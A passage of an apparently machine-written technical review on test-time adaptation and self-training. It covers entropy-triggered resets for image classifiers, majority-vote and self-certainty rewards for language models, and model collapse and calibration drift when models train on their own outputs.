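Resets on a timer discard what the network has learned whether or not anything has gone wrong. *RDumb++* describes a method that resets only after an unusual change in the predictions. It tracks a moving average μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and restores the source model when

|H − μ| / σ > k

A variant measures how far the current class probabilities are from a reference distribution instead. On nine medium-level CCC streams of one million images each, the average accuracies were:

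| Images per step | Reset every 1,000 batches | Reset on unusual entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| 5,000 | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| Average | 41.6% | 44.2% |

The benefit was largest when conditions changed quickly. Moving the network only part of the way back to the source model gave an average accuracy of 41.7%, about the same as the timer. Accuracy also varied with the threshold k, from 43.5% at 2.0 to 44.2% at 2.5 and 42.8% at 3.0, so a poor choice of k can halve the gain.

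The test for unusual entropy is better at detecting a sudden change in the images than slow drift in the model. When the images change from fog to snow, the entropy jumps and triggers a reset. During self-training, the entropy H can fall a little with every batch, and the moving average μ falls with it, so the gap between them may never become large, even as the model approaches collapse. These streams were also less than a seventh as long as those in the original CCC study.

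In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SEGA, a method that handles one image at a time and checks the model for signs of fragility. It blanks out about 10% and then 20% of the image and measures how much the entropy of the prediction changes at each step. The idea is that a collapsing model depends on narrow cues, so its predictions change sharply when part of the image disappears. SEGA restores the source model when a running average of this sensitivity rises above seven times its lowest value so far.

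SEGA also has a filter, which works almost in reverse to a confidence threshold. It skips the images with the lowest sensitivity, roughly a fifth of them, on the grounds that the model has little to learn from predictions that are already stable. Doloriel and colleagues tested the filter and the resets separately on a vision transformer:

| Version of SEGA | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
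|---|---|---|
| Source model, no updates | 55.8% | 28.2% |
| Neither filter nor resets | 62.2% | 17.4% |
| Filter only | 49.0% | 67.0% |
| Resets only | 37.7% | 11.1% |
| Both | 37.1% | 10.8% |

The filter alone improved results on one dataset and ruined them on the other, while resets accounted for nearly all of SEGA's success on both. This matches the comparison of ETA and EATA, although SEGA selects images by a different rule. In both cases, returning the model to the source model, rather than choosing which images to train on, kept it stable.

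In the same study, timed resets had error rates of 40.8% on ImageNet-C and 15.5% on CIFAR-10-C. SEGA's improvement requires more computing time because each image goes through the network three times. The ImageNet-C experiment took 224 seconds with SEGA, 87 with timed resets and 44 with the frozen model. The stream had 75,000 images, which at one image per batch allows up to 75,000 updates, fewer than in a CCC run but far more than in the August study.

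Doloriel and colleagues also ran a test on photographs of fish, repeating the same 15 kinds of damage five times with batches of varying size. SEGA's error fell from 22.5% on the first pass to 11.2% on the fifth. With timed resets, the error stayed between 27.7% and 29.1%, close to the source model's 28.9%. A model that keeps its updates can evidently keep improving when conditions return. SEGA still loses everything it has learned whenever it resets, and Doloriel and colleagues suggest partial resets as a remedy. In the CCC experiments with *RDumb++*, partial resets were less accurate than full ones.

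## Language models trained on their own majority answers and confidence

An image classifier gives each class a probability, so researchers can apply a threshold to the largest one. A language model can reach the same answer to a mathematics question through many different lines of reasoning, so no single number in its output gives its confidence in that answer. Researchers can estimate this confidence by having the model answer each question many times and counting how often the answers agree. They have used such votes to choose a model's final answer since 2022, and also as a reward in training since 2025.

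### Votes as labels

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this count into a training method, test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn a high reward more probable, and TTRL computes the reward without true answers:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the software extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, however few votes it has.
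3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. The software trains the model on 32 of the 64 solutions, making the rewarded ones more probable and the others less so.

For the last step, Zuo and colleagues mainly used GRPO, an algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share f of the solutions match the pseudo-label, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), and each of the others gets −√(f/(1 − f)). A matching solution therefore has a weight of 1/3 when agreement is 90% and 3 when it is 10%. If f equals the model's own probability of the majority answer, the average push on that answer's logit is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.3 at both 90% and 10% agreement. The push disappears only when all the solutions agree, so TTRL has no counterpart to the confidence threshold.

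The original gains were large. The table shows single-answer accuracy before and after training on each test's own questions. AIME and AMC are American school competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA has four-option science questions at graduate level.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
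| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on GPQA, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points.

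Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained this way can become more accurate than the initial model's majority vote, even though majority votes are its only training signal. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AMC, the accuracy of its single answers and of its majority vote both kept rising. Training on one question can improve the votes on another, just as training on a clear image of a truck can correct the label of a blurry one.

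### Rewards for certainty

Other methods do without votes and reward the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. The simplest reward is minus the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which makes it the text version of Tent's objective. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a related quantity, self-certainty. For a solution of T tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens, it is

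self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

where pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the distribution moves away from that. Entropy cannot fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit. With only two possible tokens, it is 0.51 when the likelier one has a probability of 0.9, 1.61 at 0.99 and 2.76 at 0.999.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each kind of reward on 7,500 mathematics problems, then tested it on other questions. These included CRUXEval, where the model predicts the output of short programs, and LiveCodeBench, where it writes programs.

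| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

On mathematics, training for self-certainty scored within about three points of training on true answers, and on code it scored higher. Some of this gain probably has little to do with reasoning. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, 71.1% after training for self-certainty and 74.7% after training on true answers. A reward for certainty can hardly have taught the model arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report that it initially produced repetitive text and learned to write coherent solutions. Much of the jump must therefore come from answering in a usable form.

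### What the idealized update does

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed what all these rewards have in common. Their starting point is the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model and a reference model. For a majority-vote reward, the best possible solution multiplies the probability of every matching solution by e to the power 1/β and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

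p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. Suppose one answer starts at 0.40, another at 0.35, and several others share the remaining 0.25:

| Round | Majority answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Over three rounds, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is.

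The theorem of He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes, which requires enough samples per question, and that every update increases its share. Under these assumptions, the model converges to giving only the initial majority answer, and the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. This rate applies to the idealized update. A single gradient step makes only part of that update, so real training concentrates probability on the majority answer more slowly. He and colleagues extend the argument to rewards for low entropy, high probability and self-certainty.

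The calculation uses the model from the previous round as the reference. If the source model were the reference throughout, the majority share would stop at 0.64, the optimum for β = 1. Keeping the reference fixed therefore limits sharpening here too, but only if β is large enough. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.005, for which the formula multiplies the odds by e^200.

Experiments on single problems mostly agreed with the theory. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

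Sharpening also reduces the variety of a model's answers. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with TTRL on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC. Single-answer accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of questions the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The model answered some questions more reliably but stopped finding correct answers to others that it had occasionally solved before.

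### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority votes worked as well as training with true answers on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Later, the reward from voting kept rising while the rewards and the model's answers became less accurate.

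The experiments tested five kinds of reward, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of solutions per question and β for each. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The models failed in different ways depending on the reward. Those trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined most slowly, even though self-certainty has no upper limit. Rewarding a solution's total probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a total probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. Adding 200 almost certain tokens, with an entropy of 0.01 each, to a 100-token solution that averages 0.30 lowers the average to 0.11 without improving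 the reasoning.

How long a model trained before collapsing depended strongly on its earlier training. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards by step 200, while a model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on true answers, so He and colleagues propose the number of steps before collapse as a test of a model's potential that takes little compute. They call the test label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Computing reward accuracy requires the true answers, and an operator without them would see only the reward rising.

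### Few problems or many

He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs on the three smallest sets with different random seeds gave the same result. With 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem soon all agreed, and its output distribution moved about half as far from the source model's as it did with 512.

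In an extreme test, training a language model on its own majority answers to 32 problems improved its accuracy on AIME and AMC, even though almost all of those answers were wrong. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Tent likewise improved a classifier using only misclassified images.

If each problem simply sharpened on its own, the size of the training set would not matter. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the effect to the parameters that problems share. In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on problem i are

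zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The model draws three answers to each problem and rewards those in the majority, which on average pushes zᵢ by

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of +. The push favours whichever answer leads, and it fades as the model becomes certain.

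Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so their pushes on v cancel. If chance then moves v slightly towards +, the lead grows on the problems that lean towards + and shrinks on the others. When p is between 0.21 and 0.79, a bigger lead means a stronger push, so the + side now pushes v harder than the − side and v moves further towards +. Outside that range, a bigger lead means a weaker push, so the − side pushes harder and v moves back.

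The outcome depends on whether the individual problems leave this undecided range before v has grown enough to overturn half of them. In one pass through the data, each uᵢ gets one push and v gets N. With more problems, v therefore moves further in the time each problem takes to settle. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the chance imbalance, a is the initial lead in log-odds, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value F can take. For λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, which is a split of about 62% to 38%, the second logarithm is 0.51. Ding's simulations suggest a value of about 2.6 for the numerator, which gives a critical number of about 510. The simulations with these settings changed from mostly stable to mostly collapsing at 536. Well below that number, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Well above it, accuracy fell to 50% because the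 model gave every problem the same answer. The closeness to the 512 problems of He and colleagues means nothing, because Ding chose λ freely.

Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, it trained on its own majority votes. An ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Ding then built a version that computes its output for the digits in both orders and subtracts one from the other, which cancels any bias shared by all inputs. This version never collapsed until Ding added a shared bias back, and with a strong enough bias almost every run collapsed.

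This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, but the formula predicted the outcome poorly in a real network. One network had almost no undecided problems at the start, so under the theory it could not collapse, yet it did in 17 of 42 runs. A full simulation based on measurements of each starting network was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, though it ranked the runs well by risk. One reason for the errors is that the links between problems change during training. Ding did not test any pretrained language model.

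Forcing the network to give each answer half the time prevented it from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It learned some other rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the sums. The image methods that balance predicted classes could in principle fail in the same way.

A deployed model faces an unlimited number of questions. Ding did not model a stream of questions, but the equations extend to one. If each question arrives only once, none has time to settle, and undecided questions keep amplifying v for as long as the updates continue. Training on the small sets that He and colleagues found safe resembles training a deployed model briefly on a few dozen questions, then stopping or returning to the source model.

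Collapse does not begin at a fixed number of steps, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models with TTRL on the 500 problems of MATH-500. With 40 passes in batches of 32, each run took about 625 steps, close to the length of the runs that collapsed on 512 problems. All five models improved. Their majority answers may have been more reliable at the start, because the models had already learned to follow instructions and the problems were different.

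### When the majority is wrong

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a vote can produce a wrong pseudo-label. One is sampling noise, where the model usually gives the right answer but a wrong one happens to win the vote. The other is a wrong population majority, where the wrong answer would win even with unlimited samples.

Their analysis assumes two possible answers and an odd number of votes, m. Let ρ be the chance that a single answer is correct. Let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that a vote of m answers disagrees with the population majority. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is then

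U = B + (1 − 2B)V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More votes drive V towards zero, which leaves U equal to B. If ρ is 60%, voting removes nearly all the errors. If ρ is 40%, it removes nearly all the correct labels:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Correct label with 1 vote | With 31 votes | With 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 87% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 13% | 2% |

If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, taking more votes makes the pseudo-label more likely to be wrong, while the vote looks more decisive. With more than two possible answers, the effect depends on whether the model's mistakes are spread out or concentrated on one answer. If the model gives each wrong answer less than 40% of the time, more votes make the correct label more likely.

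Scattered mistakes also soften the effect of a wrong label. Suppose a wrong answer wins with 20% of the votes, the correct answer has 10%, and the remaining 70% are spread across other wrong answers. Those 70% earn no reward, just as they would if the label were correct. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) suggests that this partly correct signal helps explain why majority voting works as well as it does. On that question, however, the update still favours a wrong answer over the right one.

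In one run, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority answers to AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Hardly any of these pseudo-labels were correct at any point. The average share of solutions that agreed with the majority still rose to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues' method deals only with sampling noise. It trains on pairs of solutions, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that does not, and makes smaller updates when agreement is low. Across five models and six tests, it matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 cases. It collapsed in two cases, both on AIME 2025, where the models started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. TTRL collapsed in three cases, and training with a reward for low entropy collapsed in 11.

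Reducing noise mattered most on the largest set, 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. On these questions, TTRL lowered one model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9% and another's from 53.6% to 46.0%, and a third model collapsed. The gentler method improved all five models. Many of the errors on these questions therefore seem to have been avoidable without outside information, unlike those on AIME 2025.

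### Abstaining when agreement is weak

A minimum level of agreement is the direct counterpart of the confidence threshold τ. In SCRL, a method by Yan and colleagues, the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the second answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 64 votes, it needs at least 24 votes and a lead of at least nine. Otherwise, SCRL labels no answer as correct.

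SCRL also labels an answer as wrong if it gets less than 12.5% of the votes and the solutions leading to it have at least average entropy for that question. On AMC, nearly all of these negative labels were correct. When there are many candidates, rejecting an unlikely answer is much easier than picking the right one.

A question still affects training after an abstention, unlike an image excluded by τ. Under the published formulas, every solution still gains or loses a little reward according to its entropy, and GRPO then divides the rewards by their standard deviation. If the rewards differ only because of entropy, this division turns small differences into a full-strength update towards the more certain solutions.

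With 32 votes per question, single-answer accuracy after training was:

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% | 68.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 41.6% | 25.4% |

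The gains were largest on AIME, the hardest test, and on Minerva, a set of physics-based problems. TTRL made the larger model unstable on Minerva, and the 14.5% is the model's best score before the decline. Minerva accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points by which SCRL improved the larger model's average.

The negative labels contributed more to the improvement than abstention did. When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels from the smaller model's training but kept the agreement threshold, accuracy on AIME fell from 8.4% to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%. On AMC it fell from 41.5% to 37.7%, below TTRL's result. Removing the agreement threshold instead lowered AIME accuracy to 3.9% but gave 41.8% on AMC, slightly above the full method. These differences are uncertain because AIME has only 30 questions, but they don't suggest that an agreement threshold would help by itself.

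The smaller model's loss on Minerva shows how a strict threshold can hurt training. Its answers were widely scattered, partly because equivalent formulas and differently rounded numbers counted as different answers. SCRL often abstained as a result, which left the model too few positive labels to learn from. The same trade-off between the quantity and quality of pseudo-labels limits how well strict thresholds work on images.

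A wrong answer can pass the agreement threshold if the model gives it consistently. If 70% of the solutions reach the same wrong answer and 10% reach the right one, SCRL rewards the wrong answer. It may also give the right one a negative label, because 10% is below the 12.5% limit. As with images, sharpening makes a fixed threshold less strict, for example by raising a wrong answer's share of the votes from 30% to 40%. On AMC, the share of questions with a positive label rose during training. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of improving reasoning, but growing agreement would produce the same rise in a model that was getting worse.

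CoRE uses more of the information in each solution to rescue correct answers that lose the vote. It groups solutions by their final answer and strengthens a group if its members reason in similar ways and the model was confident when it wrote them. A correct group of eight solutions can beat a wrong group of 24 only if the links between its members are more than 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the smaller group's solutions need to be only about 0.95 times as similar to each other as the larger group's, so the smaller group can win even if its solutions are no more alike. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes majority voting for discarding all information about the losing answers.

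Over 42 combinations of models and tests, CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. The gain over voting was larger on some of the harder problems. With Qwen3-8B, however, CoRE did worse than voting on three of six tests, including AIME, where it reached 42.8%, compared with 46.7% for voting. Because CoRE depends on the ranking of confidence, it makes it harder for a correct minority to win if the model is more confident in the wrong solutions.

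If a model's most common answer is wrong and the model is confident in it, majority voting and confidence both favor the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer gains votes from one round to the next, and checks answers with outside tools to stop this.

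## Language models fine-tuned on text they wrote

A developer can also fine-tune a language model directly on text it generated, without votes or rewards, as if people had written that text. Each token then serves as a pseudo-label for the words before it. Some developers do this on purpose, to improve a model or avoid paying for labels. Sumit and colleagues point out that anyone who trains on recent web pages also does it by accident.

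In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, the range of outputs narrows, rare content disappears, and performance eventually falls. Researchers call this model collapse. "Collapse" here usually means shrinking variety or steadily growing error, and it can begin well before a model is less accurate than the source model.

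The noise in small samples can produce the effect without any filter or overconfidence, even when the model is a single bell curve. Suppose a program draws some numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process with each new curve. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result of Shumailov and colleagues that the fitted variance almost surely shrinks to zero. Each fit is unbiased, but the errors multiply, so a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. The typical variance halves in about 140 rounds with 200 numbers per round, and in about 13 rounds with 20.

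### Keeping the original data

The outcome changes if the program fits each new curve to all the numbers drawn so far, including the original ones. The expected variance then levels off at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

times its initial value, which is 99.2% for n = 200 and 84% for n = 10.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for a sequence of linear models, each trained on labels from the one before. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's error. The size of the dataset explains only part of this difference. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, round i adds error proportional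 to 1/i. The total is then about 5 times the first model's error after 100 rounds, and it grows without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the first model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained each later model from scratch, either on newly generated stories alone or on those plus all the earlier stories. When the new stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on held-out stories rose in every configuration, and by the eighth round the largest model was inventing words. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. When the dataset grew but left out the original stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so text from outside the loop protected the later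 models even though no person had written it.

Accumulation did not always stop the decline. For a model that generates faces, the error still rose slowly, and the images lost details such as glasses. Accumulation also means that each round of training takes more compute than the last. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size, and performance declined gradually. According to a summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data, and how the amount of training data changes over time.

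### How much outside data a feedback loop needs

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculate how much outside data is enough. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. The developer adds both to the dataset and trains a new model from it. Taori and Hashimoto track a bias, such as the share of images that the model labels as showing women. Suppose that any model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. Then the final model's bias exceeds that of the original human data by at most

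(m + k)/m · δ

however many rounds there are.

To derive the bound, let b be the excess bias in the dataset once it has stopped changing. The m new human labels have no excess bias, and the k new model labels have at most b + δ. The excess is stable when b = (b + δ) · k/(m + k), so b = δ · k/m. The model adds another δ, for a total of δ · (m + k)/m. If the model supplies half of the new labels, the bound is 2δ, and if it supplies 80%, the bound is 5δ. If it supplies all of them, as on the camera's stream, m is zero and there is no bound.

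The size of δ depends on how the model assigns labels. In Taori and Hashimoto's example, some photographs of women in hospitals give no clue whether the woman is a nurse or a doctor, and two thirds of these women are nurses. A model that always assigns the more probable label classifies them all as nurses, while one that samples labels from its own probabilities classifies two thirds of them as nurses, so the proportion does not change.

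Feedback had little effect in one experiment and increased an existing bias in another. The first used small computer-generated images, half of which showed dogs. Feedback raised the share of "dog" predictions by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and accuracy rose because the dataset was growing. The second used photographs of everyday activities that people had labelled as female about 70% of the time. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. With δ at 0.2, the bound allowed more than 100% in both cases, so it served as a warning but not as a useful limit.

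A language model's decoding method determines whether it samples or takes the top answer. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 for 13 rounds on data in which the model wrote 80% of the new sentence endings. The average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus (top-p) sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The second increase was larger than the theorem's bound, probably because Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model and the estimate was too low for later ones.

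### Five rounds on the same questions

These studies measured error, variety or bias, whereas Sumit and colleagues measured what the loop does to confidence. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and 3,000 trivia and search questions. In each round:

1. The current model gave one short answer to each question, using top-p sampling with a cut-off of 0.95.
2. The software fine-tuned the model on all 3,000 answers, going through them twice.
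3. The fine-tuned model answered the same questions in the next round.

The training used no true answers and no filter. After five rounds, the researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training set. They ran the main versions of the experiment with three random seeds.

Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, and AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, within the noise. Changes in confidence were harder to assess, because the original model's average confidence was already 0.963 and had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature to the original model using labelled questions and applied the same temperature to the later models. With this scaling, the final model's average confidence was 0.049 above its accuracy.

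The model's most confident answers also became less reliable. Among the 120 questions on which it was most confident, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, and the number of mistakes rose from 16 to 24. The figure varied between seeds, but average precision, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking, fell clearly in all three. A confidence threshold selects answers from the top of the ranking. If a developer had used these answers as pseudo-labels, 50% more of them would have been wrong than before, although overall accuracy and AUROC had changed little.

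### Why the model became sharper

Training on exact samples from a model's own distribution should not sharpen it on average. In this loop, the entropy per token of the generated answers nevertheless fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. Sumit and colleagues traced the fall to the truncated sampling and the second pass through the answers, by changing each in turn:

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
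|---|---|
| Standard loop | 79.5% |
| Sampling without truncation (one seed) | 85.6% |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 88.1% |
| All answers, one pass | 94.4% |
| All answers, one pass, no truncation (one seed) | 100.3% |

A single pass also halves the number of training steps, which could explain the improvement by itself. Training on a random half of the answers controls for this, because two passes over half the answers take as many steps as one pass over all of them. The model trained this way lost 11.9% of its entropy per round, about twice as much as with the single pass. These figures are consistent with the second pass over an answer sharpening the model about three times as much as the first. If so, halving the number of answers would roughly halve the entropy loss, and dropping the second pass would remove three quarters of it.

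Truncation becomes stronger as the model sharpens. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of positions, so truncation left only that token to sample. After five rounds, this was true at 90% of positions.

In the run with neither truncation nor a second pass, the entropy of the generated answers stayed flat, as the theory predicts, but this was a single run. The model also did not stay calibrated on the test, where its confidence ended 0.073 too low. The entropy measurement used short written answers, while the test used multiple-choice questions, and the zero-gradient argument applies only to the distribution that produces the training text.

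### Entropy matching and reference answers

Sumit and colleagues corrected the drift in confidence with a method they call entropy matching. After each round, they set the temperature so that the current model's average entropy on the test questions equals that of the calibrated original model. The method needs labels only to calibrate the original model.

For every version of the loop except one, entropy matching gave a calibration error within 0.010 of the error from refitting the temperature on labels. Neither method made much difference to the standard loop, which had a calibration error of 0.090 with the old temperature, 0.090 with entropy matching and 0.089 with labels. Entropy matching helped more where training had changed confidence more. Qwen3-8B, a larger model, had a calibration error of 0.247 after training only on the datasets' reference answers. Entropy matching reduced this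 to 0.057, and refitting on labels reduced it to 0.059.

The method assumes that the right amount of uncertainty stays the same. That was reasonable in this experiment, where the questions stayed the same and accuracy barely changed. If users start to ask harder questions, a good model's entropy should rise, and matching the old value would make the model overconfident. An operator could run the original model on the new questions to get a new target, but that model's calibration may not hold on them.

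In one version, replacing half of each round's generated answers with reference answers unexpectedly made the model underconfident. Work on model collapse recommends this kind of anchor. Raw calibration error improved by 0.072, but measured from the calibrated starting point, the model's confidence had fallen to 0.190 below its accuracy. With a fixed threshold, such a model would reject many correct answers. Accuracy was 0.569, about the same as without reference answers, though the most confident fifth of answers was right 88% of the time. Entropy matching corrected most of the underconfidence and reduced the calibration error to 0.074. The reference answers protected the accuracy of the most confident answers but did not keep confidence calibrated, so a developer who adds them still has to recalibrate.

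### Skipping the most confident tokens

In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose truncated cross-entropy, a loss that works in the opposite way to a confidence threshold. It ignores every training token to which the model already gives a probability above a limit, usually 0.9. They argue that models give unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves, so the loss removes much of the influence of synthetic text without anyone having to identify it.

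The bell curve shows why the two rules have opposite effects, since its most probable numbers lie near the centre. If a program keeps the most probable 90% of its samples and fits the next curve to them, the variance falls by 38% in one round and by about 91% in five. If it drops the most probable 8% instead, the variance rises by about 9%, enough to offset a loss of 8% per round. Dropping too many samples makes the variance grow without limit, so this threshold also needs tuning.

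Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters through six stages. At each stage, the current model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added a new portion of human text. They asked the model questions about the first portion, which had been rewritten most often, and counted a model as having failed once its accuracy dropped below 75%. With truncated cross-entropy, the models took 2.3 times as long to fail but still failed.

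The gains on broader tests are weaker evidence about collapse. After five stages of synthetic Wikipedia text, the Llama model averaged 61.1% with truncated cross-entropy and 59.4% with the ordinary loss. After training on human text alone, it had averaged 67.8% and 65.9%, respectively. The gap did not widen as synthetic text accumulated, so most of the final advantage seems to come from truncated cross-entropy suiting the task.

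Sumit and colleagues tried the same loss in their loop, along with a related one, focal loss, which gives confident tokens less weight instead of ignoring them:

| Training in each round | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| All answers, one pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
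| Two untruncated answers per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |

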